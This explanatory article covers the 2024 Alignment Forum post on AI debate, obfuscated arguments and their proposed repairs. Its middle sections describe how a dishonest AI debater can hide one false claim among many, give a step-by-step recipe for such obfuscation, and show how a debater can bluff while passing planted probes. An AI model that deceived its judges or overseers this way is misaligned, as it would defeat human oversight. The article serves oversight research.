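# "Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments" (2024): why recursive AI debate fails and how it might be repaired

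## Modelling human judgement as an oracle

Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving published *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* on the AI Alignment Forum on 20 June 2024. The post is about debate, a training game in which two AIs argue about an answer and a human judgement decides which of them earns the reward. It analyses debate using computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. It restates a guarantee for cases where a human could in principle check every step of the AI's reasoning, shows that a natural extension to harder cases fails, and considers a repair that works for some problems but not others.

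Brown-Cohen worked at Google DeepMind. Irving had worked there and at OpenAI before moving to the UK AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute. The institute has remained interested in the problem. Its May 2025 research agenda, *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, links to the post, and UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open questions for outside researchers, recommends it as reading. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) had proved the guarantee slightly earlier, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, and the first half of the post largely summarises that work.

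### Supervising work that is too long to check

An AI system learns from feedback, so someone or something has to tell good output from bad repeatedly. In the game of Go, a short program can determine the winner from the final board. When developers tune a chatbot, a rater reads two sample answers and picks the better one. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask what happens when the output is the text of a law. Their example is Robert Moses, a New York official who never held elected office but drafted laws that gave him enormous personal power through a few well-placed phrases. Legislators passed the laws without noticing what those phrases did. A rater who skims a draft would miss them too. Expert lawyers who read every line might catch them, but that would be very expensive for a single training example. The hope behind debate is that an opponent as skilled as Moses will find the phrase and point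 it out, so that the human has only the phrase to judge.

Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. In their version, two agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The agents learn by playing this zero-sum game against copies of themselves.

The theoretical argument for debate was an analogy in which an algorithm replaces the human judge. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Without debaters, such a judge can check one proposed solution, which lets it handle the class NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can handle PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited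 time. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

The proof takes a few lines. One of the hardest problems in PSPACE is to decide whether there is a choice of x₁ such that, for every y₁, there is a choice of x₂, and so on, that makes a given formula true. This is already a game in which one debater picks the x's, the other picks the y's, and the judge evaluates the formula at the end.

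The 2018 result, as *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) restates it, assumes "perfect" debaters with unbounded computing power. A protocol can therefore satisfy the theorem even if the honest debater can win only by searching through every possible solution, which no language model can do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that the 2018 analysis leaves open whether the dishonest debater has the advantage when computing power is limited.

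### Programs that consult a human

In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box that a computation can ask a question and get an answer from in one step. Brown-Cohen and Irving model human judgement as an oracle H, where H(z) is 1 if the answer to question z is yes and 0 if it is no.

Both debaters can consult H, and so can the verifier V, the procedure that applies the rules and declares a winner. A debater does so by predicting what a human would say, based on its training, while V does so by asking a real person. Only V's queries take human time, so only those count towards the human effort a debate requires. The model assumes that the debaters predict people accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede is a generous assumption, but not that they report their predictions honestly.

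The task itself is a program M, a set of instructions in ordinary language, some of which call for human judgement. In the post's example a researcher wants a meta-analysis of whether caffeine improves learning in college students, and writes a plan:

1. Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Keep only randomised controlled trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks, and drop any study with clear methodological flaws.
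3. Run the statistics with a random effects model.
4. Use meta-regression to look for sources of difference between the studies.

Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" requires judgement, so the second instruction calls H, perhaps once for every study. The input x is the existing scientific literature. The class P^H consists of problems like this one, which ask whether a polynomial-time program, known in advance and able to call H, outputs 1 or 0 on x.

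Suppose the researcher supplies no plan and asks the AI whether caffeine helps, leaving it to devise a plan, justify it and carry it out. The AI then has to produce a witness w, consisting of the plan and its justification, and M becomes a program that checks the justification step by step and then executes the plan. The question is now whether any w exists for which M(x, w) = 1. These problems form NP^H. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider them arguably the most important for safety, since an AI that proposes a course of action and argues at length that it will have the desired effect is offering such a witness.

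An AI could run either program alone and fill in its own predictions of H. But nobody would have a reason to believe the result without checking each prediction, and there may be thousands.

### Checking one disputed step

Let T be the number of steps in a run of M. Any of them might be a question for a human, so full checking could take as many as T human judgements. The first debater, A, claims that M outputs 1, and the second, B, disputes it. The protocol is very simple:

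1. A writes out a transcript of the whole run, including a claimed answer for every query to H.
2. B points to one step that A has allegedly got wrong.
3. V reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on, and checks it with at most one query to H. If the step is correct, A wins; otherwise B wins.

Suppose A is defending a wrong answer. A correct run of M ends in the right answer, so A's transcript must differ from it somewhere. The first step that differs is wrong, even though everything it relies on is right. B can find this step by running M and comparing the result with the transcript, which takes about as much work as solving the problem. If A is instead honest and right, every step is correct, and B has no error to point to no matter how much computing power B has.

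Two properties make this precise. Completeness means that an honest A with a correct answer can win: when the true answer is yes, V outputs 1 with probability at least c, whatever B does. Soundness means that an honest B can defeat an A who defends a wrong answer: when the true answer is no, V outputs 1 with probability at most s, whatever A does. The definition requires c to be above one half and s below it. The protocol above achieves c = 1 and s = 0, so the honest side always wins. The definition also limits the computing time of the honest debater but not the dishonest one. This is how Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalise the aim that telling the truth should be easier than lying, so that it can be proved.

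The honest debater does O(T log T) work, where O(·) ignores constant factors, which is only slightly more than solving the problem takes. V makes O(1) queries to H, a number that does not grow with T. The protocol is called "doubly-efficient debate" because both the honest debater and the verifier are efficient. V saves time by not reading the whole transcript. A variant in which V reads everything needs a different design. A states what the computation looked like at its midpoint, B picks the half that contains the error, and they repeat this until a single step remains.

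For problems in NP^H, A first outputs the witness w, and the debate is then about the run of M on x and w. The time bound assumes that the honest debater already has w. Finding a witness, such as a good plan, may take far more computation than defending it, and the theorem does not count that computation.

In training, A and B play this game against each other, and a person rates one step per debate. After training, no human takes part in the debate, and the user trusts A's output as long as B raises no objection. The theorem shows that the honest side has a winning strategy that a bounded AI could carry out. Training may not find that strategy, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues state their conclusion as what should follow if training succeeds.

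### When people disagree

Real raters disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw. To allow for this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues let H give random answers, as if each query went to a person drawn at random. At each step A states the probability that H would answer yes, for example that three quarters of people would call a certain caffeine study flawed. The two debaters then pick the answer by a joint coin flip. Each supplies a number between 0 and 1, they add the two and keep the fractional part, and the answer is yes if the result is no greater than A's probability. Neither debater can bias the flip alone. If B thinks A's probability is wrong, B stops the debate, and V puts the question to a sample of people and compares their answers with A's figure.

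This works only if small errors in the probabilities cannot add up to a different conclusion. The theorem therefore requires M to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probabilities of H's answers shift by at most δ, the probability that M outputs 1 must shift by less than K times δ. An average over a population easily meets this condition, but whether an odd number of people would say yes does not, because one changed answer flips the result.

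The debater's work rises to O(K²T log T), the human queries rise to O(K²), and the guarantee weakens to completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5, a gap that repeated debates can widen. When K is a constant, the number of human answers still does not grow with T. But with the constants in the published protocol, one disputed step at K = 1 requires about 20 million answers, so I would not assume that a labelling team could supply them. A machine-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

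### Why the proof has to work for any oracle

Adding a second AI takes substantial resources, and complexity theory seems at first to offer a way to do without one. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a powerful prover with no opponent can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true statement in PSPACE. The proof turns logical formulas into polynomials, so that "x and y" becomes xy and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The verifier then tests the prover's claims about the resulting polynomials at randomly chosen numbers, most of which are neither 0 nor 1. A false claim about a polynomial fails at almost every such point.

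The verifier can't run this test when the formula contains a human judgement H, because it would have to know what H answers when one bit of the question has the value 17. A rater can say whether a caffeine study has a clear flaw, but has no opinion of a study with a 17 in place of one of its bits. The algebra requires a formula for whatever is being checked, and we have no formula for human judgement.

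In complexity theory, a result relativises if it stays true when every party gets access to the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, and it fails with probability one for an oracle that gives random answers. Debate, which uses competition where the single-prover theorem uses algebra, does relativise. In the 2018 proof, the judge evaluates the formula only once, at ordinary 0s and 1s, and can call H to do it. In the doubly-efficient protocol, V queries H only on questions already in the transcript.

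This is a rule of thumb for testing safety proposals. If the verifier is a formal proof checker rather than a person, the algebraic methods may be usable again. The rule also doesn't imply that every scheme for human oversight needs an opponent. *How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 conference paper, objects that debate assumes two AIs of equal ability, one of them truthful, and constructs single-prover proofs meant for computations that consult human judgement or an outside database. Because IP = PSPACE fails for some oracles, such proofs cannot cover all of PSPACE for every oracle without a further assumption, but they may well cover enough to be useful.

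### When the transcript is too long to write

Everything so far assumes that A can write the transcript. Brown-Cohen and Irving think that, at least for anyone who accepts the extended Church–Turing thesis, it goes too far to claim that some AI reasoning has no version a human could check step by step. According to this thesis, a standard computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slow-down. Human judgement and whatever the AI does are both computations, so the human-checkable version should be at most polynomially longer than the AI's own.

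The weaker form of the objection still holds, and it is a serious problem because a polynomial can be as large as n¹⁰⁰. In the paper's illustration, the human-checkable argument has T steps, where T is about the size of the whole dataset used to train a language model. During training, the model learned shortcuts that reach the answer in t steps, where t is around T^(1/100). Reasoning that takes the AI ten steps would then take 10¹⁰⁰ steps in a form that a person could follow. The human would only have to check one line, but the honest debater would need O(T log T) work to produce the transcript that contains it. A can write out the version with t steps, but H cannot judge those steps.

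## How recursive debate breaks down

### A second oracle

Brown-Cohen and Irving add a second oracle, D, which represents whatever the AI debaters can answer using learned heuristics, including questions that human judgement can't answer. Both oracles can now return 1 for yes, 0 for no, or ⊥ for "I don't know".

Two assumptions relate D to H. The first is that whenever D(z) = ⊥, H(z) = ⊥. D therefore answers every question that H can answer, and may also answer questions for which H returns ⊥. The second assumption limits how much stronger D can be than H, since human judgement would be useless for supervising an arbitrarily stronger oracle. It requires a program, M_sim, that queries only H and reproduces D's answer to a question z in about c(|z|) human-judgeable steps, where |z| is the length of the question.

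### Expanding only the disputed step

Suppose that M takes t steps, that each question it puts to D has length t, and that c(|z|) = |z|. One query to D then expands into t human-judgeable steps, and a transcript with every query expanded has t² steps. Recursive debate avoids writing most of them. The two-level protocol in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* goes like this:

1. A writes out a transcript of M, with a claimed answer for every query to D.
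2. B points to one step that A has allegedly got wrong, such as the answer to a question z.
3. A writes out a transcript of M_sim on z, which consults only H.
4. B points to one allegedly wrong step in this second transcript.
5. V checks that step and declares the winner, as in doubly-efficient debate.

A writes two transcripts of t steps each. With t = 1,000 that makes 2,000 steps, against 1,000,000 for the full version.

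The same idea extends to a hierarchy of oracles D₁, D₂ and so on, with H at the bottom. Each oracle can answer everything the one below it can, and a program Mᵢ that consults only Dᵢ can compute Dᵢ₊₁'s answers. The debate starts at the top. A writes a transcript that relies on one oracle, B disputes one answer in it, and A expands that answer into a transcript that relies on the next oracle down. Once a transcript relies only on H, V checks a single step. If each expansion takes about t steps, k levels take about k·t steps, while the full transcript would have about t^k. With t = 1,000, five levels take about 5,000 steps instead of 10¹⁵. With 100 levels, ten steps of AI reasoning that would fill 10¹⁰⁰ steps in human-judgeable form could be debated in about 1,000 steps.

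*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. A submits a large change to a program, and B claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. A traces the function line by line on that input. B disputes one line, a call to a library. A cites the library's documentation, and B replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge only has to look up which version is installed. In doubly-efficient debate, A would have had to document in advance how and why every piece of the code works.

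### One false answer among a thousand

The protocol fails even with two levels. In doubly-efficient debate, B can predict every answer H would give and compare it with A's. But suppose D returns ⊥ for every question in the transcript. An honest A would have to write ⊥ each time. A dishonest A writes 0 or 1 instead, and in the worst case exactly one of these answers is false. When B runs M, the oracle returns ⊥ in all the same places, so B has nothing to compare A's answers with and, like A, doesn't know which one is false.

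B could expand the questions one by one until it finds a false answer. That may take 1,000 expansions of 1,000 steps each, or the million steps that recursion was supposed to avoid. If B instead picks one answer at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. Otherwise, A defends a true answer and wins. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, likewise describes the opponent as unable to do better than random guessing.

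The formal model is slightly imprecise here. As the post defines it, M_sim returns exactly what D returns, including ⊥, so expanding any one question would expose A's bluff. The argument works only if the long computation settles questions that the shortcut leaves open.

B might simply object that neither side knows the answers. But V cannot consult D to confirm this, and a dishonest B could raise the same objection to a transcript that is entirely true. (The repair that Brown-Cohen and Irving go on to consider has B test A with planted questions.)

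### Two secret primes

This matters because constructing such a transcript can be very easy for A, as a standard example from cryptography shows.

Suppose the question is whether x is prime, where x is the product of two large secret primes, p and q. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that x is not prime, without finding a factor. Finding p and q is much harder, and the security of RSA encryption depends on that difficulty. AI has helped to factor a 270-digit number, but Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, still considers the 617-digit RSA-2048 beyond classical computers. The rumours described in Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) were unconfirmed at the end of November.

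Debater A claims that x, the product of two primes p and q, is prime. To support this, A splits the numbers between 1 and x into 1,000 intervals and claims that each contains no factor of x. Writing this down takes almost no work. At most two of the claims are false, the ones for the intervals that contain p and q. Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test, so both know that the argument has a flaw. But B can't say where it is without knowing roughly where a factor lies, and a method for working that out at every level of the debate would also factor x.

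If B picks an interval at random, A splits it into 1,000 smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. For a number as long as RSA-2048, the intervals shrink to single numbers after about 206 rounds. By then, B has in effect picked a random number below x. The judge divides x by that number, almost certainly finds a remainder, and declares A the winner.

### Physics debates with human players

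Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best strategy in a debate might be too hard to compute. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, ran into this problem while testing debate with people in place of the AIs.

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they ran in the second half of 2019. Two debaters who understood physics argued over a question from the book *Thinking Physics*, one honestly defending the right answer and the other defending a wrong one, before a judge who knew much less. One question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. In later rounds, it accepted only judges who got all five questions right on a critical reasoning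 test and at least one easy physics problem wrong.

Early debates, in free text, did not work reliably even with clever judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, so the team made both sides break their arguments into claims and examine one claim at a time. Dishonest debaters then exploited vague wording. For example, they could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice together with its air bubble or the ice alone, depending on which part of the argument was being challenged. To prevent this, the team added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved before it was clear which meaning would help the opponent's case.

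Arguments that neither debater fully understood had no such remedy. In one early case, Barnes played both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. The honest side argued that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

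In December 2020, *Debate update* named this the obfuscated arguments problem. By then Barnes and Christiano believed that a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. They published argument trees for three of the questions, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each node in a tree is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the dishonest answers to the questions below a node are supposed to imply the dishonest answer at the node. Each tree contains a mistake, but Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it except by looking at every node. At the early forks, it was unclear even which half contained the mistake.

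The evidence for this is weaker than later papers imply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work and is probably where some debates will tend to end up. But Barnes told Filan in a podcast interview (2021) that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. They had come up with a number of these arguments, looked them over, and judged that someone could get good at producing them with practice. They also had not systematically checked whether other physicists could find the flaws. The experiments therefore make the problem plausible outside cryptography, but they don't establish how often a trained debater would succeed.

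### A recipe for obfuscation

Barnes and Christiano also give a general method. The debater starts with an answer to defend and picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to help establish the answer if the judge grants it. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both arguments by the same method.

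They illustrate this in formal logic. Let F be a false claim, and let P be a statement with a 50% chance of being true. The debater claims both P and P ⇒ F ("if P, then F"). One of the two must be false, but nobody knows which. To defend them, the debater picks two more statements, Q and R, which also have a 50% chance of being true, and makes four claims:

- Q ⇒ P
- (Q ⇒ P) ⇒ P
- R ⇒ (P ⇒ F)
- (R ⇒ (P ⇒ F)) ⇒ (P ⇒ F)

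The first two claims together imply P, and the last two imply P ⇒ F, so all four together imply F. If P is false, then P ⇒ F is true, because an implication with a false premise counts as true, and the last two claims are therefore true as well. In that case, the first claim is false if Q is true, and the second is false if Q is false. If P is true, the first two claims are true, and whether R is true determines in the same way which of the last two is false. Exactly one of the four claims is therefore false, and if P, Q and R are independent, each claim is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, the debater has 1,024 claims, one of which is false.

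This version involves no hard cryptographic problem, only a supply of statements whose truth neither debater knows.

### Why the judge can't tell

Barnes and Christiano offer the factoring example only as an illustration and do not think it would defeat debate. In their version, the two sides argue about whether RSA-2048 has prime factors. The honest debater runs a primality test and gives a two-step proof that the test works. The first step is that a certain lemma is true, and the second is that the lemma implies the test never wrongly calls a number composite. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater can only reply that one of those two claims must be false, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the two steps of the proof. But a judge could probably tell the difference. Proofs that primality tests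 work are fairly short, so anyone who thinks one contains a mistake should be able to find it, whereas nobody expects a debater to factor RSA-2048.

The judge of a physics debate has no such clue. One debater, A, says that a long argument is unlikely to contain a flaw, and the other, B, says that it very probably does. If the argument is honest, every step the judge checks will be correct. If it has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a randomly chosen step will still be correct 99.9% of the time. A rule that A wins unless B locates an error therefore rewards obfuscation and gives up soundness. Letting B win by expressing general doubt would give up completeness, because B could then defeat any long argument, even a correct one.

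Judges can't identify the dishonest argument by its length or complexity either. Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees for two honest physics arguments, and each had about 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. The debaters' widest disagreement at the ends of the branches was between roughly 100% and 96%. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

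Honest experts often know an answer from experience and have to construct a separate, longer argument for a lay judge, so checking whether an argument reflects how the debater reached the answer is not a reliable way to catch a dishonest one. An opponent's argument may also look wrong to experts because of their experience, but it is hard to turn that hunch into steps a judge can check. Barnes, for example, said that a needlessly mechanical argument might look "a bit fishy" to her when an argument from energy would be simpler.

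How often a lie can take this form is disputed. In the comments on the 2024 post, one reader argued that an obfuscated argument has to spread its chance of error over many parts, which is easy with intervals of numbers but may often be difficult elsewhere, because most lies would soon lead to contradictions. Someone suggested in reply that weak obfuscation is common, for instance when A is asked for the best option and stops searching early, but that B can usually expose it by searching a little longer. In the factoring case, a little more work doesn't help B, because partial progress toward finding a factor is of no use.

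*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe, treats obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail to match full human checking. Barnes and Christiano had concluded from the problem that if debaters have only polynomial time, debate can be trusted only for problems in MA, where a randomised polynomial-time procedure can check a written proof, instead of all of PSPACE. An argument then has to be short enough to search, or robust enough that it could be wrong only if it contained many errors. The number of errors required depends on the depth of the tree. Barnes and colleagues point out that each time a claim splits in two and the honest debater has to guess which half to challenge, about half of the remaining errors end up out of reach. After ten guesses, an argument that began with 1,000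 errors has about one left for the honest debater to find.

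## Challenging a debater with planted questions

In the factoring example, B knows that A's argument is flawed but can't tell V where. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* then considers a repair in which B tries to show that A is bluffing, without having to find the flaw. To do this, B tries to catch A answering yes or no to a question for which D returns ⊥.

This is easy for factoring. B picks two new primes, p′ and q′, and multiplies them to get y. It then asks a fresh copy of A, which has not seen the transcript for x, a question about y, such as whether y has a factor in an interval that contains p′. In the transcript for x, A answered no to every question of this kind. If the copy also answers no, B knows that the answer is false, and the debate can continue about y. A splits the interval as before, but this time B knows p′ and can challenge the part that contains it in every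 round. When V divides y by p′, it finds no remainder and declares B the winner.

B has to choose its primes in the same way as whoever chose the primes behind x. If those have 300 digits and B's have 200, A can see that y is not a typical question and correctly answer ⊥. The repair therefore depends on two conditions:

- B can generate a trapdoor instance, meaning a hard question z′ together with a secret w that lets B answer it efficiently, even though D(z′) = ⊥.
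- A cannot tell trapdoor instances from the questions that come up in the debate.

The term comes from cryptography, where a trapdoor is a secret that makes a hard calculation easy for whoever holds it.

### The modified protocol

The new version of recursive debate gives B a second option in each round:

1. A writes out a transcript of M, with a claimed answer for every query to D.
2. B either disputes a step in the transcript, as before, or generates a trapdoor instance z′ and puts it to a fresh copy of A.
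3. If the copy answers 0 or 1, B may make z′ the disputed question. If the copy answers ⊥, B has to dispute a step in the transcript after all.
4. A writes out a transcript for the disputed question that relies on the next oracle down, and B again has both options.
5. Once a transcript relies only on H, B points to one step and V checks it.

If the copy answers z′ correctly, B gains nothing by pursuing it. If the answer is wrong, B makes z′ the disputed question and uses the secret to follow the error down. In the factoring case, B uses p′ to pick the right interval at every level. The first condition doesn't guarantee that B can follow the error in general, because it only requires that B can answer z′ itself. To win, B also has to find a false step in A's transcript for z′, and then in the transcript below that.

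V never finds out whether x is prime. A loses the debate about x because it bluffed about y. The planted question doesn't hurt an honest A, which answers ⊥ whenever D does. B then has to return to the transcript, which contains no errors, and loses. The rules can't make A lose just for answering ⊥, because a dishonest B could then beat an A with a correct argument by asking it to factor a number that nobody can factor.

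### A hash problem with a fixed target

Brown-Cohen and Irving then look for problems where B cannot produce trapdoor instances. Their first test case uses a cryptographic hash function h, which is quick to compute but which nobody knows how to run backwards. Here, h takes 2n bits and returns n bits. The problem is as follows:

- Given a string x of n bits, find a string w of n bits such that h(x, w) is all zeros.

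This is a "proof-of-work" problem. Bitcoin miners try one input after another to solve an easier version, in which only the first part of the output has to be zeros. Checking a proposed w takes a single evaluation of h, so the problem is in NP.

To plant a question, B needs a pair (x, w) that hashes to all zeros, and x has to look like a random string. But a random pair has only a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of hashing to all zeros, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷ when n = 256. Choosing w first doesn't help, because B would then have to search for x instead. Finding even one such pair is infeasible, and B would need a new one for every challenge.

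A can therefore claim that a given x has no solution, and B can neither refute the claim nor show that A doesn't know whether it is true. If h behaves like a random function, the claim is true for about 37% of strings.

This counterexample rules out trapdoors as a general solution, but it doesn't show how often the difficulty would arise, since nobody needs to debate whether a random string has a solution of this kind. A natural problem that breaks down into hard subproblems for which B cannot plant questions would be a more damaging counterexample, and Brown-Cohen and Irving invite readers to find one.

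### Choosing the solution first

A small change to the problem makes planting easy:

- Given strings x and y of n bits each, find a string w of n bits such that h(x, w) = y.

An ordinary instance consists of a random x and a random y. To make a trapdoor instance, B picks x and w at random, computes y = h(x, w), and gives A only x and y. Every trapdoor instance has a solution, while about 37% of ordinary instances have none, but a debater with limited computing power can't tell the two kinds apart without w.

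Brown-Cohen and Irving's tentative explanation is that B can now choose the output. In the first problem the output had to be all zeros, but here B can pick the solution first and accept whatever output results, much as B did when it picked p′ and q′ and multiplied them.

The same trick works for some combinatorial problems. In planted clique, the task is to find a group of nodes in a network that are all linked to one another. B can pick a group and add the missing links. In k-SAT, the task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause contains k variables, some of them negated, and is satisfied if at least one of these comes out true. B can pick the values first and then decide which variables to negate so that every clause is satisfied.

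This suggests a general recipe for problems of the form "given x and y, find w such that M(x, w) = y", in which B picks x and w and computes y. But y also has to look right, and it is unclear how B should choose x and w to ensure this. In the 3-SAT version (three variables per clause), for example, A may be able to detect a planted solution. There are eight ways to negate the variables in a clause, and seven of them satisfy the clause for the values B picked. If B chooses one of the seven at random, each variable appears in the form that agrees with B's solution four times out of seven, instead of half the time. In a formula with many clauses per variable, A could detect this by counting how often each variable is negated.

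### Pairing each problem with its negation

The third test case tries to guarantee a match by restricting which problems can come up. Each problem now consists of an input x and a checking program M, and the task is to find a w such that M(x, w) = 1. Let ¬M be the program that outputs 1 exactly when M outputs 0. The restriction is that

P[(x, M)] < poly(n) · P[(x, ¬M)],

where P is the probability that a problem comes up and poly(n) is some polynomial in the problem's size. Neither version of a problem can then be vastly more common than the other.

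Under this restriction, B can plant a question without any search. It draws a problem (x, M) and picks any candidate w. If M(x, w) = 1, then w solves the problem, and B gives A (x, M). If M(x, w) = 0, then w solves the negated problem, and B gives A (x, ¬M) instead.

Unfortunately, the negated problem can be much harder than the original. Brown-Cohen and Irving use the example of the shortest path problem, which asks whether a network with n nodes contains a simple path (one that visits no node twice) of length at most k from node s to node t. Here w is a path, and M checks that it has at most k links. Standard algorithms solve this problem quickly even for large networks.

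The program ¬M accepts a path if it has more than k links. The negated problem is therefore to decide whether some simple path is longer than k, not whether every path is, which would be as easy as the original problem. This is the longest path problem, which is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. When k = n − 2, for example, the problem is to decide whether a route from s to t visits every node exactly once. If shortest path problems come up in debates, the restriction forces longest path problems to come up nearly as often, and an honest A with limited computing power can't be expected to solve them. Brown-Cohen and Irving reject the restriction for this reason.

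The planted questions also may not match the real ones as intended. "Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments" argues that the two differ in frequency by at most a polynomial factor, which B can correct by discarding some of its samples. But B gets a longest path question only when the path it happened to draw has more than k links, which almost never happens when k is close to the maximum. B's samples will then contain almost none of the hardest questions, and B can't restore them by discarding others.

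### Which problems have trapdoors

Brown-Cohen and Irving don't know exactly which class of problems the modified protocol can solve, and they would like a cleaner definition of when planting works. They suggest that the natural distribution of problems, such as that of the training data, might help. B would then have to imitate only the questions that come up, not every question someone could pose. They don't propose a protocol that uses this idea. One obstacle is that A partly controls which questions come up. In the NP version of the debate, A supplies the witness, such as a plan of action, and could choose one that leads to questions B cannot plant.

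In a comment collected in *All of Beth Barnes's Comments + Replies*, Barnes suggested studying the dishonest argument instead. We might be able to show that A can construct obfuscated arguments only in particular circumstances, and that we can recognise those circumstances. As a test case, she proposed trying to build an obfuscated argument about primality testing and seeing whether something makes this difficult. A harder case would be an AI whose justification is "I learnt this from many relevant examples in the training data", because that justification naturally rests on many small pieces of evidence.

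Irving replied to her in *All of Geoffrey Irving's Comments + Replies* that one would somehow have to show that gaps as wide as the one between having nothing and having a factor occur only alongside extra structure that a protocol can exploit. In factoring, that structure could be the ease of multiplying two primes, which lets B make its own y. The first hash problem is discouraging because it has an equally wide gap between having nothing and having a solution, but gives B no way to plant a question.

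### When A admits ignorance

Another reader of the post objected that A could answer "I don't know" to the planted question. The published rules don't penalize this answer, and B then has to go back to the transcript and guess, as it did before the repair. A dishonest A can therefore bluff in its transcripts and be honest whenever someone puts a single question to a fresh copy. It doesn't have to distinguish y from x to do this, because being asked one question in isolation already reveals the challenge.

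The reader added that A might know the secret factors of x. The fresh copy would notice that it doesn't know the factors of y and could behave differently because of this. Its ignorance about y would then not be evidence of what A knows about x.

Irving replied that the protocol would need a "coupling argument" to link the difficulty of the two questions. If A kept saying "I don't know" to similar questions, that would then be evidence that A can't reliably answer the one in the debate. But he conceded that he and his colleagues didn't know how to formalise this similarity usefully, and so couldn't make the protocol work.

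One possible patch is to let B also put questions from the transcript to fresh copies of A, mixed in with planted ones. If the copies can't tell the two kinds apart, an A that always answers ⊥ will contradict its transcript, and an A that always answers no will sometimes be wrong about a planted question. But this works only if a fresh copy knows everything the original A knew. An honest A may have worked something out earlier, such as the factors of x, that a fresh copy would take far too long to rediscover. The copy would then answer ⊥ to a question that A had answered correctly, and the honest A would lose the debate.

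At the end of the reply, Irving announced a different protocol with better properties. This was presumably the one Brown-Cohen and Irving described in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), in which B assigns probabilities to A's subclaims and no longer has to say which of them is false.

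## Replacing the search for a flaw with probabilities

Prover-estimator debate shifts the job of finding an error from B to A. A, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and B, the estimator, only states how likely each one is to be true. A must then pick a subclaim whose probability B got wrong and say whether B's estimate is too high or too low.

Suppose A splits a false claim into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. One is false, and neither side knows which. B says the main claim is false and gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If A says that 90% is too low for one of them, A gains 0.1 if that subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average, A gains 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. A also gains nothing on average by saying that 90% is too high. If A splits the chosen subclaim into ten more in the same way, B gives each of those a 99% chance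 of being true, and A again breaks even. In recursive debate, A would have won nine debates out of ten with the same argument after a single split.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare B to a code reviewer, who often can't find the bug in a messy program but can tell roughly where bugs are likely and ask for tests. If the programmer can't show that any of the reviewer's doubts are unreasonable, the doubts stand.

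### Scoring the estimates

The full protocol also checks whether B's probabilities are consistent from one round to the next:

1. A answers the main question yes or no, and B states the probability that the answer is yes. V draws a random answer with that probability, and A earns a small reward if it matches A's own.
2. A says whether B's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
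3. B assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the others. V draws a set of answers from these probabilities and works out what they imply for the current claim. A gains if the result differs from B's earlier probability in the direction A named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
4. A picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the process repeats.
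5. In the last round, a human judges the current claim, and V scores B's probability against the human's answer.

B's payoff is the negative of A's. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, so the human's verdict at the end counts most.

### Why B can afford to do this

B's probabilities can be wrong as long as they are indistinguishable from the truth to A. This means that A can't reliably tell the true answers from answers drawn from B's probabilities, so it can't gain by naming errors.

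To prove that B can achieve this efficiently, Brown-Cohen and colleagues hold A's strategy fixed and repeatedly correct B's probabilities. They start with arbitrary probabilities and look for a test that distinguishes them from the truth on average, using only a few queries to A. They adjust the probabilities to do better on that test, then look for another. A standard result about online gradient descent, a method for making such adjustments, limits the number of corrections needed, so B's final strategy can be computed with a limited number of queries to A.

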